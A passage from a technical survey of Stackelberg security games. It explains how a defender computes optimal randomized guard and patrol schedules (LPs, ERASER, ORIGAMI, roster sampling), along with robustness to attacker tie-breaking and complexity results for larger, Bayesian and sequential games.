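| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower can't observe the leader's strategy, she plays a, he plays B, and she gets 2. If he can fully observe it, she commits to an even mix of a and b, which leads him to play A, and she gets 6.5.

Suppose that outsiders can't tell a from b, or c from d. Nobody will believe that the leader plays b, because a looks the same and always gives her a higher payoff. But she can credibly play a half the time and d the other half if the follower splits his play evenly between A and B. Against that response, c and d both give her 2.5, so she has no reason to swap them. Her average payoff is 3.5. She would prefer to play a every day, but observers would notice.

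A security agency can use visible guards to deter attackers, because it can build a reputation for where it posts them. It can't do this with hidden guards, so it should post them wherever they do the most good against the attacks it expects. When the agency uses both kinds, Conitzer proves that finding the leader's best solution is NP-hard, even if each group contains only two strategies.

### The trouble with ties

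The assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour looks odd, since he has no reason to help her. It matters in practice because an optimal defence usually creates ties. Coverage that makes one target less attractive than the others is wasted, so the best defence tends to leave several targets equally attractive, like A, B and C in the four-target game.

The standard justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that she can make him strictly prefer the option she wants with a tiny adjustment, such as playing an action 49.9 per cent of the time instead of 50. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that for almost all payoffs in ordinary two-player games, she can get as close as she likes to the strong Stackelberg payoff even if he breaks every tie against her.

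Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that schedules can make the adjustment impossible. In one of their examples, a single guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| Target | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Defender, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
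| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the guard spends half the time with the first three targets. The attacker then expects 0 from each of them and −2 from target 4. He breaks the tie by striking target 2, which gives the defender 50. But no adjustment to the guard's time makes the attacker strictly prefer target 2. If the guard spends slightly less time with the first three targets, the attacker prefers target 3, and if slightly more, he prefers target 1. The defender gets roughly 0 in both cases.

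She can do better if she stops trying to make the attacker choose target 2. If the guard spends just over 9/14 of the time with the first group, the attacker strictly prefers target 4, and she gets about 8.8. This is the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which Guo and colleagues define as the defence with the best outcome that she can bring about by small adjustments. They find it by discarding the targets that she can never make the attacker strictly prefer to all others, then solving the game with the remaining targets. This takes about as long as finding the ordinary solution.

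The problem nearly disappears if resources can skip targets, because the defender can then reduce coverage of the target she wants the attacker to strike without changing coverage elsewhere. The same condition makes a Stackelberg defence a Nash defence. Korzhyk and colleagues and Guo and colleagues disagree about how widely it holds. The former count port patrols among the cases that satisfy it, while the latter use them as an example of limited schedules.

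Guo and colleagues also tested random games with 400 to 800 targets. In 18 to 38 per cent of games, depending on the setting, the strong Stackelberg solution overstated the payoff the defender could guarantee. In 4 to 14 per cent, a different defence would have guaranteed her more. The solution was therefore wrong more often about the payoff than about which defence to use.

These rates probably depend on how the games were built, because the failure requires an exact coincidence in the payoffs. In the example above, if target 2 were worth slightly more to the attacker, the defender could make him strictly prefer it, and if it were worth slightly less, it would never tie for best. The simulations drew rewards from the whole numbers 0 to 5 and penalties from −5 to 0, which makes such coincidences common. An agency that scored its targets on a similar scale could have the same problem.

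Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, raise a broader objection that doesn't depend on schedules. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the leader's chosen strategy that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if the payoffs in a two-player game are drawn from any continuous distribution, with probability 1 the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

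The 2×2 game at the start of this section shows why. As the leader plays U more often, her payoff changes along a straight line until the follower switches from R to L, then drops to a different line. Each line is highest at one of its ends, so the optimum is either a pure strategy or the point where the follower switches. At that point, her two possible payoffs (here 3.5 and 1.5) would be equal only by coincidence.

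This doesn't contradict von Stengel and Zamir. The leader can secure 3.49, but only by choosing odds very close to the point where her payoff drops sharply. A follower who misjudged those odds by a couple of percentage points, or who didn't mind giving up 0.02, might play L and leave her with about 1.5. A commitment that beats every Nash equilibrium generally has to be mixed, so the games where commitment helps most also have this weakness.

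The result does not apply to zero-sum games, because when the attacker is indifferent, so is the defender. The theorem also assumes that every entry of the payoff table is drawn independently, whereas in a security game all the deployments that cover a target give the same payoff if that target is attacked. But the weakness still appears in the version of the four-target game where C is worth only 1 to the defender. At the exact equilibrium odds, she loses 0.97 if the attacker picks C and 3.87 if he picks A or B.

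One remedy is to plan for an attacker who may settle for slightly less than his best payoff. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) let the follower (the attacker) choose any response that pays him less than δ below his best, and assume he picks the one that hurts the leader (the defender) most. The leader then chooses the strategy that gives her the highest payoff under that assumption. The definition doesn't depend on why the follower deviates, so it covers poor observation, mistakes, and errors in the leader's estimate of his payoffs.

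How much the leader loses by this caution depends on how strongly she can make the follower prefer a given response. Let Δ be the largest margin such that, for each of his responses, she has a strategy that makes it better for him than any other by at least Δ. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Gan and colleagues prove that she loses at most δ/Δ compared with the strong Stackelberg payoff, provided that δ is smaller than Δ. She can achieve this by mixing into her strong Stackelberg strategy a share δ/Δ of the strategy that makes him prefer the response she wants by the widest margin.

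The defender can lose more by ignoring the danger. In one constructed game, the ordinary Stackelberg strategy does at least 0.25 worse than the robust one against such a follower. However, even approximating a robust solution is NP-hard in general.

In the modified four-target game, the defender can find this defence by hand. She stops guarding C and splits the guard's time between A (62.5 per cent) and B (37.5 per cent). The attacker then expects 4 at C and 3.75 at both A and B. He still strikes C if he is willing to accept up to 0.25 less than his best expected payoff, and she loses 1 instead of 0.97. If he might accept an even lower payoff, no division of the guard's time will reliably keep him away from both A and B. The same split is still her best choice, but the average loss she has to plan for rises from 1 to 3.75.

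## How is the best defence computed in the simplest games?

In the simplest security games, such as the four-target game, there is one attack and each resource covers one target. A defender can solve these games exactly, even with thousands of targets. The usual starting point is *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006), which gives a method for any two-player game with a leader and a follower.

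### One linear program for each attack

A single linear program over the defender's probabilities can't handle the jump in her payoff when the attacker switches targets.

Conitzer and Sandholm fix a target t* in advance and find the defender's best mixed strategy among those that make attacking t* a best response for the attacker. They repeat this for every target and keep the strategy that gives the defender the highest expected utility.

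Write p_s for the probability of deployment s, and U_d(s, t) and U_a(s, t) for the two players' payoffs when the attacker strikes t and the defender has drawn s. The program for t* is:

maximise Σ_s p_s U_d(s, t*)

subject to:

- Σ_s p_s U_a(s, t) ≤ Σ_s p_s U_a(s, t*) for every target t
- Σ_s p_s = 1
- p_s ≥ 0 for every deployment s

Each program maximises the defender's expected payoff from an attack on t*. The first constraint ensures that no other target gives the attacker a higher expected payoff than t*, and the other two make the p_s a probability distribution. The first constraint allows ties, which the final comparison between programs breaks in the defender's favour, as a strong Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

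*Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games* (Kroer, 2022) gives an inspection game small enough to solve by hand. Each cell shows the inspector's payoff, then the inspectee's.

| | Cheat | Don't cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Don't inspect | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

If she inspects with probability p, he expects 1 − 10p from cheating and 0 from behaving. The program for "cheat" therefore requires p to be at most 0.1. Her payoff is −10 + 4p, which is −9.6 at best. The program for "don't cheat" requires p to be at least 0.1, and her payoff is −p, which is −0.1 at best. She keeps the better result, so she inspects one time in ten and he doesn't cheat. In the Nash equilibrium she inspects equally often, but he cheats one time in five and she gets −2.

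The four-target game needs four programs, one for each target. The programs for A, B and C each give the defender −120/31, or about −3.87. The program for D has no solution, because one guard can't make the other three targets less attractive than D. If a successful attack on C costs the defender only 1, as in the previous section's variant, the programs for A and B still give −3.87 but the program for C gives −0.97, so the defender uses the solution to C's program.

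The method runs in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding even one Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, and Korzhyk and colleagues count this difference as a practical advantage of the Stackelberg model. The method is still used, for example by Mutzari and colleagues, who solve one linear program per candidate attack in their game of drones over a city. Each candidate attack is a plan for a whole series of moves.

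### Replacing deployments with coverage probabilities

The weakness of this method is the size of the payoff table. The method needs one unknown for every deployment, and with ten guards and 100 targets there are about 17 trillion deployments.

Most of that table is repetition. Suppose two guards protect the four targets. The six possible deployments are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. If the attacker strikes A, the first three all give the same payoffs, and so do the last three. All that matters is the total probability of the deployments that include A:

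c_A = p_AB + p_AC + p_AD

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues therefore drop the deployments and use the coverage probabilities as the unknowns. With n targets and m interchangeable guards, the program for t* becomes:

maximise c_t* U_d^c(t*) + (1 − c_t*) U_d^u(t*)

subject to:

- U_a(t) ≤ U_a(t*) for every target t
- 0 ≤ c_t ≤ 1 for every target t
- Σ_t c_t ≤ m

As before, U_a(t) is the attacker's expected payoff at t. The last constraint limits total coverage to the number of guards. For 100 targets and ten guards, the program has 100 unknowns instead of 17 trillion and needs 400 payoff values.

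Korzhyk and colleagues put the program in this form, with one copy per target. Their version also allows for guards who can cover different targets, such as a dog team that can't work in some terminals. For each guard and each target that guard can cover, the unknown is the probability of sending the guard there. Each guard's probabilities must add up to at most 1.

The original 2009 algorithm, ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources), combines all the copies in one program. It adds a switch a_t for each target, which is 1 if the attacker strikes t and 0 otherwise, and a constant Z that is much larger than any payoff:

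maximise d

subject to:

- a_t is 0 or 1 for every t, and Σ_t a_t = 1
- 0 ≤ c_t ≤ 1 for every t, and Σ_t c_t ≤ m
- d − U_d(t) ≤ (1 − a_t) Z for every t
- 0 ≤ k − U_a(t) ≤ (1 − a_t) Z for every t

At the struck target, 1 − a_t is zero, so the third line limits d to at most the defender's payoff there. At every other target, Z makes the limit too loose to matter. The fourth line makes k at least the attacker's payoff at every target and equal to it at the struck one, so the struck target must be a best response.

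ERASER is a mixed-integer program because its switches must be whole numbers, and such programs can take exponential time to solve in the worst case. The separate linear programs avoid that risk. *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games* (Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues, 2016) shows that a single linear program is also enough when there is only one type of attacker. Its unknowns are the joint probabilities that the attacker strikes one target while the defender covers another. A solution is in effect a weighted average of solutions to the separate programs, so it can't be better than the best of those.

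### The ORIGAMI algorithm

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues also developed ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), a method that needs no optimisation software. It builds up the attack set (the targets tied for most attractive) one target at a time.

The algorithm sorts the targets by what the attacker gains if they are unguarded. It starts with the most attractive target and gives it just enough coverage to bring it level with the next one. It then covers both until they are level with the third, and so on until the guards run out. To bring target t down to an attacker payoff of q, the defender needs:

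c_t = (U_a^u(t) − q) / (U_a^u(t) − U_a^c(t))

In the four-target game this is 1 − q/value. The table shows the coverage needed at each stage.

| Attacker's payoff | A | B | C | D | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no guard) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (B joins) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 (C joins) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 2 (D would join) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.97 |

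One guard provides a total coverage of 1, which is enough to bring A and B down to 4 but not enough to bring all three targets down to 2. The remaining 1/15 is split among A, B and C in the proportions 1/10 to 1/6 to 1/4, which keep the attacker's payoffs at the three targets equal. This lowers the attacker's payoff by another 4/31, to 120/31. The final coverage is 19/31 at A, 11/31 at B and 1/31 at C.

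Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, give a formula for the case where the attacker gets nothing at a guarded target and no target has a guard all the time. If m guards share their time among the k most valuable targets, the coverage probabilities 1 − q/value must add up to m, so:

q = (k − m) / (sum of 1/value over those k targets)

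If the defender covers only A and B, q is 1/(1/10 + 1/6) = 3.75. The attacker could then get 4 at C, so the defender must cover C too. With A, B and C covered, q is 2/(31/60) = 120/31, or about 3.87, which is below C's value of 4 and above D's value of 2, so the answer is consistent. With all four targets covered, q would be 2.95, and D would need negative coverage to be worth that much to the attacker.

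ORIGAMI also stops if a target reaches full coverage. This happens in the earlier variant where a guard at A stops only 30 per cent of attacks, because lowering the attacker's expected payoff at A to match B's would take a coverage of 4/3.

As the previous section explained, the defender's best defence in these games also keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. The algorithm therefore never uses the size of her payoffs, which decide only which of the tied targets he strikes. Since he breaks ties in her favour, another tied target can't hurt her and may help, so the algorithm makes the attack set as large as it can.

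The printed pseudocode for ORIGAMI has the inequality reversed in its test for running out of coverage, so an implementation should follow the paper's written description instead.

ORIGAMI's running time grows with the square of n, the number of targets. Lerma and colleagues reduce this to linear time in the case their formula covers. They take the median value among the targets still in doubt as a trial cut-off, assume that the defender guards everything above it, and calculate q. From q, they can usually tell whether the cut-off is too high or too low, which settles half of the doubtful targets. The total work is proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + ..., which is less than 2n. If guarded targets can still be worth something to the attacker, their method takes time proportional to n log n.

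A similar approach works when the attacker strikes several targets at once and can't observe the defence. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, sort the possible Nash equilibria into seven types by which targets each player always, sometimes or never chooses. Their algorithm tries each type in turn, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of targets.

### Turning probabilities into rosters

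The defender still has to turn the coverage probabilities into an assignment of guards for each day. With one guard, she just draws a target using those probabilities. With two or more, she has to choose combinations of targets that produce the right coverage without sending two guards to the same place.

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues explain why interchangeable guards can always produce the required coverage probabilities by choosing randomly among deployments. The possible lists of probabilities form a solid shape with flat faces, and every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. When total coverage equals m, at least n − 1 of the n probabilities at any corner are 0 or 1. The total is a whole number, so the last probability must also be 0 or 1, which makes each corner an actual deployment. Casorrán and colleagues prove the same for defences that leave some guard time unused.

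Korzhyk and colleagues use the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem to find the deployments, even when the guards differ. They put the probabilities in a table with a row for each guard and a column for each target. If no row or column adds up to more than 1, the table is, by the theorem, a weighted average of tables containing only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in any row or column. Each of those tables is a roster that sends each guard to at most one target and no two guards to the same target.

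Suppose the defender in the four-target game has two guards. Guard 1 can work only at A or B, and guard 2 only at B, C or D. The best coverage leaves the attacker with an expected payoff of 120/61, or about 1.97, the same as for two guards who can go anywhere. The table gives the probabilities as days out of 61.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 49 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
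| Guard 2 | 0 | 29 | 31 | 1 | 61 |
| Target covered | 49 | 41 | 31 | 1 | 122 |

Drawing each guard's post separately would not work, because both guards would be at B on about 9 per cent of days. B would then be covered 58 per cent of the time instead of 67, and the attacker could expect 2.53 from attacking it.

Instead, the defender can take out one roster at a time:

| Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Days used | Days left |
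|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 29 | 32 |
| A | C | 20 | 12 |
| B | C | 11 | 1 |
| B | D | 1 | 0 |

The rosters add up to the right number of days for every guard and target. Each day the defender draws one of the four rosters, with probabilities 29/61, 20/61, 11/61 and 1/61.

She has to choose how many days to give each roster so that no target ever needs more days than remain. If she began by using A and C for all 31 of C's days, 30 days would be left but B would still need 41, so both guards would have to be at B on some days. The theorem guarantees that she can always find a next roster that respects this limit.

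The number of rosters stays manageable. Korzhyk and colleagues cite an algorithm that needs at most on the order of (m + n)² rosters and runs in time proportional to (m + n)^4.5. *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations* (Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, 2023) shows that n + 1 rosters are always enough if the coverage is achievable. In its detailed results for games with 10 to 40 targets and guards who each cover one target, finding the rosters took at most 0.02 seconds.

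When guards are interchangeable, the defender can use a shortcut called comb sampling. She lays the coverage probabilities end to end as segments on a line, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and marks that point and every one-unit step after it. She then guards the targets whose segments contain a mark. No segment is longer than one unit, so the marks always fall on different targets. With the coverage in the table above, this produces the same four rosters.

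Different sets of rosters can have the same coverage, but the choice between them matters if the attacker sees part of the day's deployment. In the rosters above, whenever one guard is at D, the other is at B. An attacker who saw the guard at D would know that A was open and attack it, gaining 10. The defender could get the same coverage by using AB on 29 days, AC on 19, BC on 12 and AD on 1. An attacker who saw the guard at D would then attack B, which is worth only 6.

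*Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) gives an algorithm that accounts for such leaks when choosing the rosters. The algorithm took about three minutes per game with 20 targets and 10 guards, while comb sampling took seconds.

This depends on each guard covering one target at a time. If a guard can cover several at once, the program may return coverage probabilities that no set of rosters can produce.

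### How much time the compact methods save

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues compared their algorithms with DOBSS, then the fastest general solver, on a computer with 2 GB of memory. DOBSS lists every deployment and can also handle several types of attacker. ERASER-C in the table is a version of ERASER for air marshals, who each cover two flights.

| Game | Deployments | DOBSS | Compact method |
|---|---|---|---|
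| Los Angeles airport, 8 terminals, 6 dog teams | 784 | 0.94 seconds | 0.23 seconds (ERASER) |
| Air marshals, small example | about 6,000 | 4.74 seconds | 0.09 seconds (ERASER-C) |
| Random payoffs, 20 targets, 5 guards | 15,504 | 4.68 minutes | 0.002 seconds (ERASER) |
| Air marshals, large example | about 85,000 | out of memory after 7 minutes | 1.57 seconds (ERASER-C) |
| Random payoffs, 3,000 targets, 25 guards | about 10^60 | too large to run | 13.3 minutes (ERASER), seconds (ORIGAMI) |
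| One million targets, 10,000 guards | not given | too large to run | 1.51 hours (ORIGAMI) |

The million-target result comes from a single run, and the air marshal examples combine real flight data with invented payoffs. Memory was the main obstacle for DOBSS. With five guards, it couldn't reliably solve random games with more than 20 targets because it needed more than about 1 GB. At the airport, where the list of deployments was short, the compact method saved less than a second.

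DOBSS was a weak baseline in one respect, because it lists every deployment in advance, which a solver doesn't have to do. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues compared the compact programs with a method that adds deployments only as needed, using games with 10 to 50 targets and two to eight types of attacker. The gap was much smaller in easy games, and the other method was sometimes faster. With 20 targets, five guards and two types of attacker, it took 0.81 seconds and ERASER took 1.88. In harder games the compact programs were clearly better. ERASER solved every game within 20 minutes, while the other method solved 78 per cent of them in that time and failed to finish some within three hours.

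## What makes larger games hard to solve?

The number of possible deployments grows much faster than the number of targets. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues compare the 784 deployments at Los Angeles airport with the 17 trillion ways to assign ten guards to 100 targets. Checking all 17 trillion at a million per second would take more than six months. With 20 guards, checking every deployment at that rate would take about 17 million years.

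A large game need not be hard to solve when each guard covers one target, because the compact program avoids the list. Once a guard can cover several targets at a time, the difficulty depends on which combinations of targets the rules allow.

### Coverage that no roster can deliver

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. To apply it to the four-target game, suppose A and C are outbound flights, B and D are return flights, and two air marshals each fly one round trip. The first marshal can fly either A and B or C and D. The second can fly either A and D or C and B.

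The compact program gives each of these four trips a probability of one half. Flight A then gets 0.5 from the first marshal and 0.5 from the second, which adds up to 1, and so do the other three flights. The program therefore promises full coverage and an average loss of zero. These are the deployments that actually exist:

| First marshal | Second marshal | Flights covered | Flight left open |
|---|---|---|---|
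| A and B | A and D | A, B, D | C |
| A and B | C and B | A, B, C | D |
| C and D | A and D | A, C, D | B |
| C and D | C and B | B, C, D | A |

The marshals always meet on one flight, so one of the other flights has no marshal. The program adds up half a marshal from each trip on the shared flight and wrongly treats the total as one whole marshal every day.

The defender's only real choice is which flight to leave open. With the usual values of 10, 6, 4 and 2, she should leave A open on 6 days in 61, B on 10, C on 15 and D on 30. The attacker then expects 60/61, or about 0.98, from attacking any flight, the same as with three guards who can go anywhere.

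Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues knew that their program for air marshals could return impossible coverage, and they named odd cycles as a cause. Suppose six targets form two groups of three, and a guard can cover any two targets in the same group. With three guards, the program assigns each of the six pairs a probability of one half, which adds up to full coverage of every target. But fully covering each group takes two guards, so three guards can cover at most five targets.

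Each round trip pairs an outbound flight with a return flight, so round trips contain no odd cycles. The four-flight example still fails because the two marshals can fly different trips. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In tests on realistic flight data, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues found that even simple heuristics produced assignments close to the coverage the program computed.

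### Which schedules make the game hard

A game isn't necessarily hard just because one program returns coverage that the guards can't provide, since another method might work. Korzhyk and colleagues determined which combinations of schedule size and guard type make the game hard. They assume that there is only one attack and that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them.

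| Guards | One target each | Two targets, one outbound and one return | Any two targets | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Different | Efficient | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The NP-hardness results hold even for zero-sum games, so they don't come from any complication in the payoffs.

The game with two groups of three targets belongs in the "any two targets" column with interchangeable guards, where the compact program fails but an efficient method exists. The method returns to the full list of deployments but examines only a few of them. It repeatedly finds the set of pairs that covers the greatest total weight of targets. This is a variant of the matching problem, which computer scientists have known how to solve quickly for decades.

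For schedules of three targets, there is a short proof of hardness that starts from exact cover by triples, a puzzle known to be NP-hard. The solver gets a set of items and a list of allowed triples, and has to decide whether some of the triples cover every item exactly once. With 30 items, for example, the solver needs ten triples from the list that don't overlap.

Korzhyk and colleagues turn the puzzle into a security game. Each item becomes a target, each allowed triple becomes a schedule, and the defender gets one guard for every three items. She receives 1 if the attacker strikes a covered target and 0 if he strikes an uncovered one. She can guarantee an average of 1 only if every target always has a guard, which requires ten triples that cover all 30 items. Any fast method for solving the game would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

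If a class of games is NP-hard, no method can solve every game in it quickly unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. Many individual games in the class may still be quick to solve.

### Solving the game and choosing one deployment

The matching problem appeared in that method because the defender needed to find a single best deployment. Xu proves that this step, which he calls the defender's best-response problem, is unavoidable. In this problem, each target has a weight of zero or more, and the defender must find the deployment that covers the greatest total weight.

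The weights come from the attacker's mixed strategy. If he strikes target t with probability y_t, covering t improves the defender's average payoff by

w_t = y_t × (U_d^c(t) − U_d^u(t))

In the equilibrium of the original four-target game, the attacker strikes A, B and C with probabilities 6/31, 10/31 and 15/31. The weights are 60/31 for each of these targets and 0 for D, so a single guard does equally well at A, B or C.

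Xu's theorem covers all games with the same set of allowed deployments, whatever their payoffs. The zero-sum games in such a family can be solved efficiently if and only if the best-response problem can. The same is true of finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, or the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender. In ordinary two-player games, finding the best Nash equilibrium for one player is NP-hard even when the whole payoff table is available, so security games are unusually tractable in this respect.

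**From best response to equilibrium.** Xu works with the attacker's side of a zero-sum game, which has few unknowns. The attacker chooses his probabilities y_t and a number r to

minimise r + Σ_t y_t U_d^u(t)

subject to r being at least the total weight w_t that each deployment covers. The y_t must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

There is one constraint for each deployment, so there may be trillions, but a single best-response calculation checks them all. It finds the deployment with the greatest weight. If r is at least that large, it satisfies every constraint. If r is smaller, it violates the constraint for that deployment. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that a fast check of this kind is enough to solve a linear program in polynomial time, however many constraints it has. The same calculation also gives the defender's solution.

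The reverse direction, from equilibrium to best response, is more surprising because solving a game means finding the best guarantee against one attacker, while the best-response problem allows any weights. Xu connects the two problems through a third, testing whether the defender can achieve a given list of coverage probabilities. By another result of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, a fast algorithm for this test also gives a fast algorithm for finding the deployment with the greatest weight.

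The test uses a zero-sum game built from the list, where x_t is the coverage listed for target t. If x_t is positive, the defender's payoff at t is 1/x_t when the target is covered and 0 when it isn't, so coverage x_t gives her an average of 1. If x_t is zero, her payoff is 2 when the target is covered and 1 when it isn't, so she gets 1 with no coverage. She can guarantee at least 1 only if some mix of deployments gives every target t coverage of at least x_t.

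In the four-flight example, we can test whether the marshals can cover every flight every day by setting the payoff to 1 for a covered flight and 0 for an open one. The defender's best plan leaves each flight open a quarter of the time and guarantees a payoff of 0.75. This is below 1, so full coverage is impossible. We can test whether 0.75 coverage of every flight is achievable by raising the payoff for a covered flight to 4/3. The same plan now guarantees 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, so that coverage is achievable.

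The test still accepts a list that the defender can't match exactly, as long as she can cover every target at least that much. For example, an air marshal who covers two flights can't cover only one. Xu closes this gap by allowing imaginary deployments that leave out some targets. Leaving out a target never helps because no weight is negative, and a tiny bonus for each covered target makes the search return a real deployment.

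The theorem implies that methods that avoid the best-response problem can work only for security games where that problem is already easy. Researchers had tried such methods, for instance using extensions of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem.

The words "whatever their payoffs" matter, because Xu also gives games with particular payoffs that are easy to solve even though their best-response problem is NP-hard. In one example, a road joins every pair of junctions. The roads are the targets, all equally valuable, and a patrol at a junction protects every road that meets it. The defender can choose the junctions at random. With ten junctions and three patrols, this protects each road about 53 per cent of the time, and by symmetry she can't do better. If the roads had arbitrary weights, finding the three best junctions would be a special case of an NP-hard problem. An agency whose targets have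 a convenient pattern of values may therefore have an easier game than the theorem suggests.

### Airports, flights, boats and screening

The theorem lets a modeller judge how hard a new security game is to solve by looking at its best-response problem, which computer scientists have often already studied. Xu does this for several applications.

| Application | What the defender must find | Known problem | Difficulty |
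|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport | The targets with the largest weights, up to the number of guards | Sorting a list | Efficient |
| Police who can only patrol near their station | The best pairing of officers and targets | Bipartite matching | Efficient |
| Air marshals who cover several flights | The tours that cover the greatest weight together | Maximum coverage | NP-hard in general |
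| Patrol boats protecting moving ferries | The best routes through places and times | Minimum-cost flow | Efficient |
| Airport passenger screening | The best use of limited screening equipment | Packing | NP-hard in general |

The US Coast Guard had to schedule patrol boats to protect the Staten Island ferries in New York. The modeller divides the water into positions and the day into time steps, then links a position at one step to a position at the next if a boat can get there in time. A boat's schedule is a path through this network. The number of paths is enormous, but the patrols can be treated as a flow through the network, and standard algorithms find the best flow quickly.

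Some patrolling games in space and time are harder. Xu mentions a zero-sum one for which earlier researchers had shown that the best-response problem is NP-hard but hadn't determined how hard it is to find an equilibrium. His theorem shows that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard too.

Scheduling air marshals is hard for a different reason. Two tours may include the same flight, and a second marshal on that flight adds nothing, so the value of a tour depends on where the other marshals are going. The defender can still account for these overlaps efficiently when the marshals are interchangeable and fly simple round trips, as the table by Korzhyk and colleagues shows, but in general she can't when the tours are longer.

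An air marshal covers several targets, but in passenger screening a single passenger may need several resources, such as an X-ray machine, a metal detector and a chemical test. Each machine can handle a limited number of passengers, so the defender has to fit as many important passengers as possible into the available capacity. Xu points out that even with one passenger per flight and equal weights, this includes the NP-hard independent set problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked.

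### Several kinds of attacker

So far the defender has known exactly who she is facing. In a Bayesian game, the attacker can be one of several types, such as a thief or a terrorist, each with his own payoffs. The defender knows how likely each type is but not which one she faces.

When the defender could face several types of attacker, solving one linear program for each possible attack is no longer enough, because she has to consider every combination of the types' responses. Two types and four targets give 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, while ten types and 100 targets give 100^10 = 10^20. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment in a general Bayesian game is NP-hard.

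An approximate answer would often be good enough, but Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala show in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that even this is hard to guarantee. One simple method is to pick one of the τ types at random and use the best strategy against that type. The guess is right with probability 1/τ, so if the leader's payoffs are never negative, she gets on average at least 1/τ of the best possible payoff, which is only a tenth when there are ten types.

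They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more. For any positive ε, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a fraction 1/τ^(1−ε) of the best payoff in every game unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. This holds even if the follower has only two actions.

The proof turns a network into a game with one follower type for each point. The payoffs ensure that the leader can't get two linked types to both take the action she wants. To do well, she has to find a large group of types with no links between them, which is the independent set problem again.

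A leader who wants to maximise her payoff against the worst type faces an even harder problem. Letchford and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even to tell whether she can guarantee a payoff of 1 or only 0. These results apply to general games with freely chosen payoffs. Security games have more structure, so the limits on approximation don't automatically carry over to them.

### Several attacks, and moves in sequence

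An attacker who can strike several targets at once also has many more options. If he can hit ten of 100 targets, he has 17 trillion possible attacks, the same as the number of ways the defender can deploy ten guards. That is far too many to solve a linear program for each one.

*Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), which applies game theory to checks on quantum computers, reports a result by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr for attackers who can make several attacks. If the damage from separate attacks adds up, Nash equilibria can still be computed efficiently, but computing the defender's best commitment is NP-hard. The reverse holds in general two-player games, where the commitment is easier to compute than an equilibrium. Xu's theorem that the two problems are equally hard does not cover this case because it assumes a single attack.

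Games in which the players take turns are hard to solve for a similar reason. For example, a guard might respond to suspicious behaviour, and the attacker might then react to the guard. A plan must specify what to do in every situation the player could recognise, so an attacker who faces 20 separate yes-or-no decisions has 2^20 plans, or more than a million. The basic method would need a linear program for each plan, and each program would need a constraint for every other plan.

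*Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Bošanský and Čermák) shrinks these programs by describing a strategy through the probabilities of sequences of moves, so each program grows only in proportion to the size of the tree of possible moves. There are still too many programs, so the paper combines them into one, with a yes-or-no variable for each of the follower's sequences. In the paper's experiments, this method solved games several orders of magnitude larger than the basic method could.

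Solving a program with yes-or-no variables can still take exponential time. Letchford and Conitzer had already shown that the problem is NP-hard when the players can't see everything and chance plays a part. The combined program shows that the problem is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

### Attackers who choose a route

Some attackers have to travel through a network to reach a target or escape. In *MLN-EIGS* (2026), a fugitive tries to leave a road network while police units try to intercept him. His strategy is a list of junctions with the time he reaches each one, and the police catch him if a unit is at a junction when he reaches it. The defender's payoff is the probability of catching him.

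The number of routes alone makes such a game large. A street grid of 10 by 10 blocks has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and a grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion.

A more basic problem is that coverage probabilities no longer contain enough information. Suppose the attacker's route uses two roads, and each has a guard half the time. If one guard moves between the two roads, the attacker always meets him. If two guards are either both on the route or both elsewhere, the attacker gets through half the time. Each road has the same coverage in both cases, so a program that tracks only coverage can't compute the attacker's chance of getting through.

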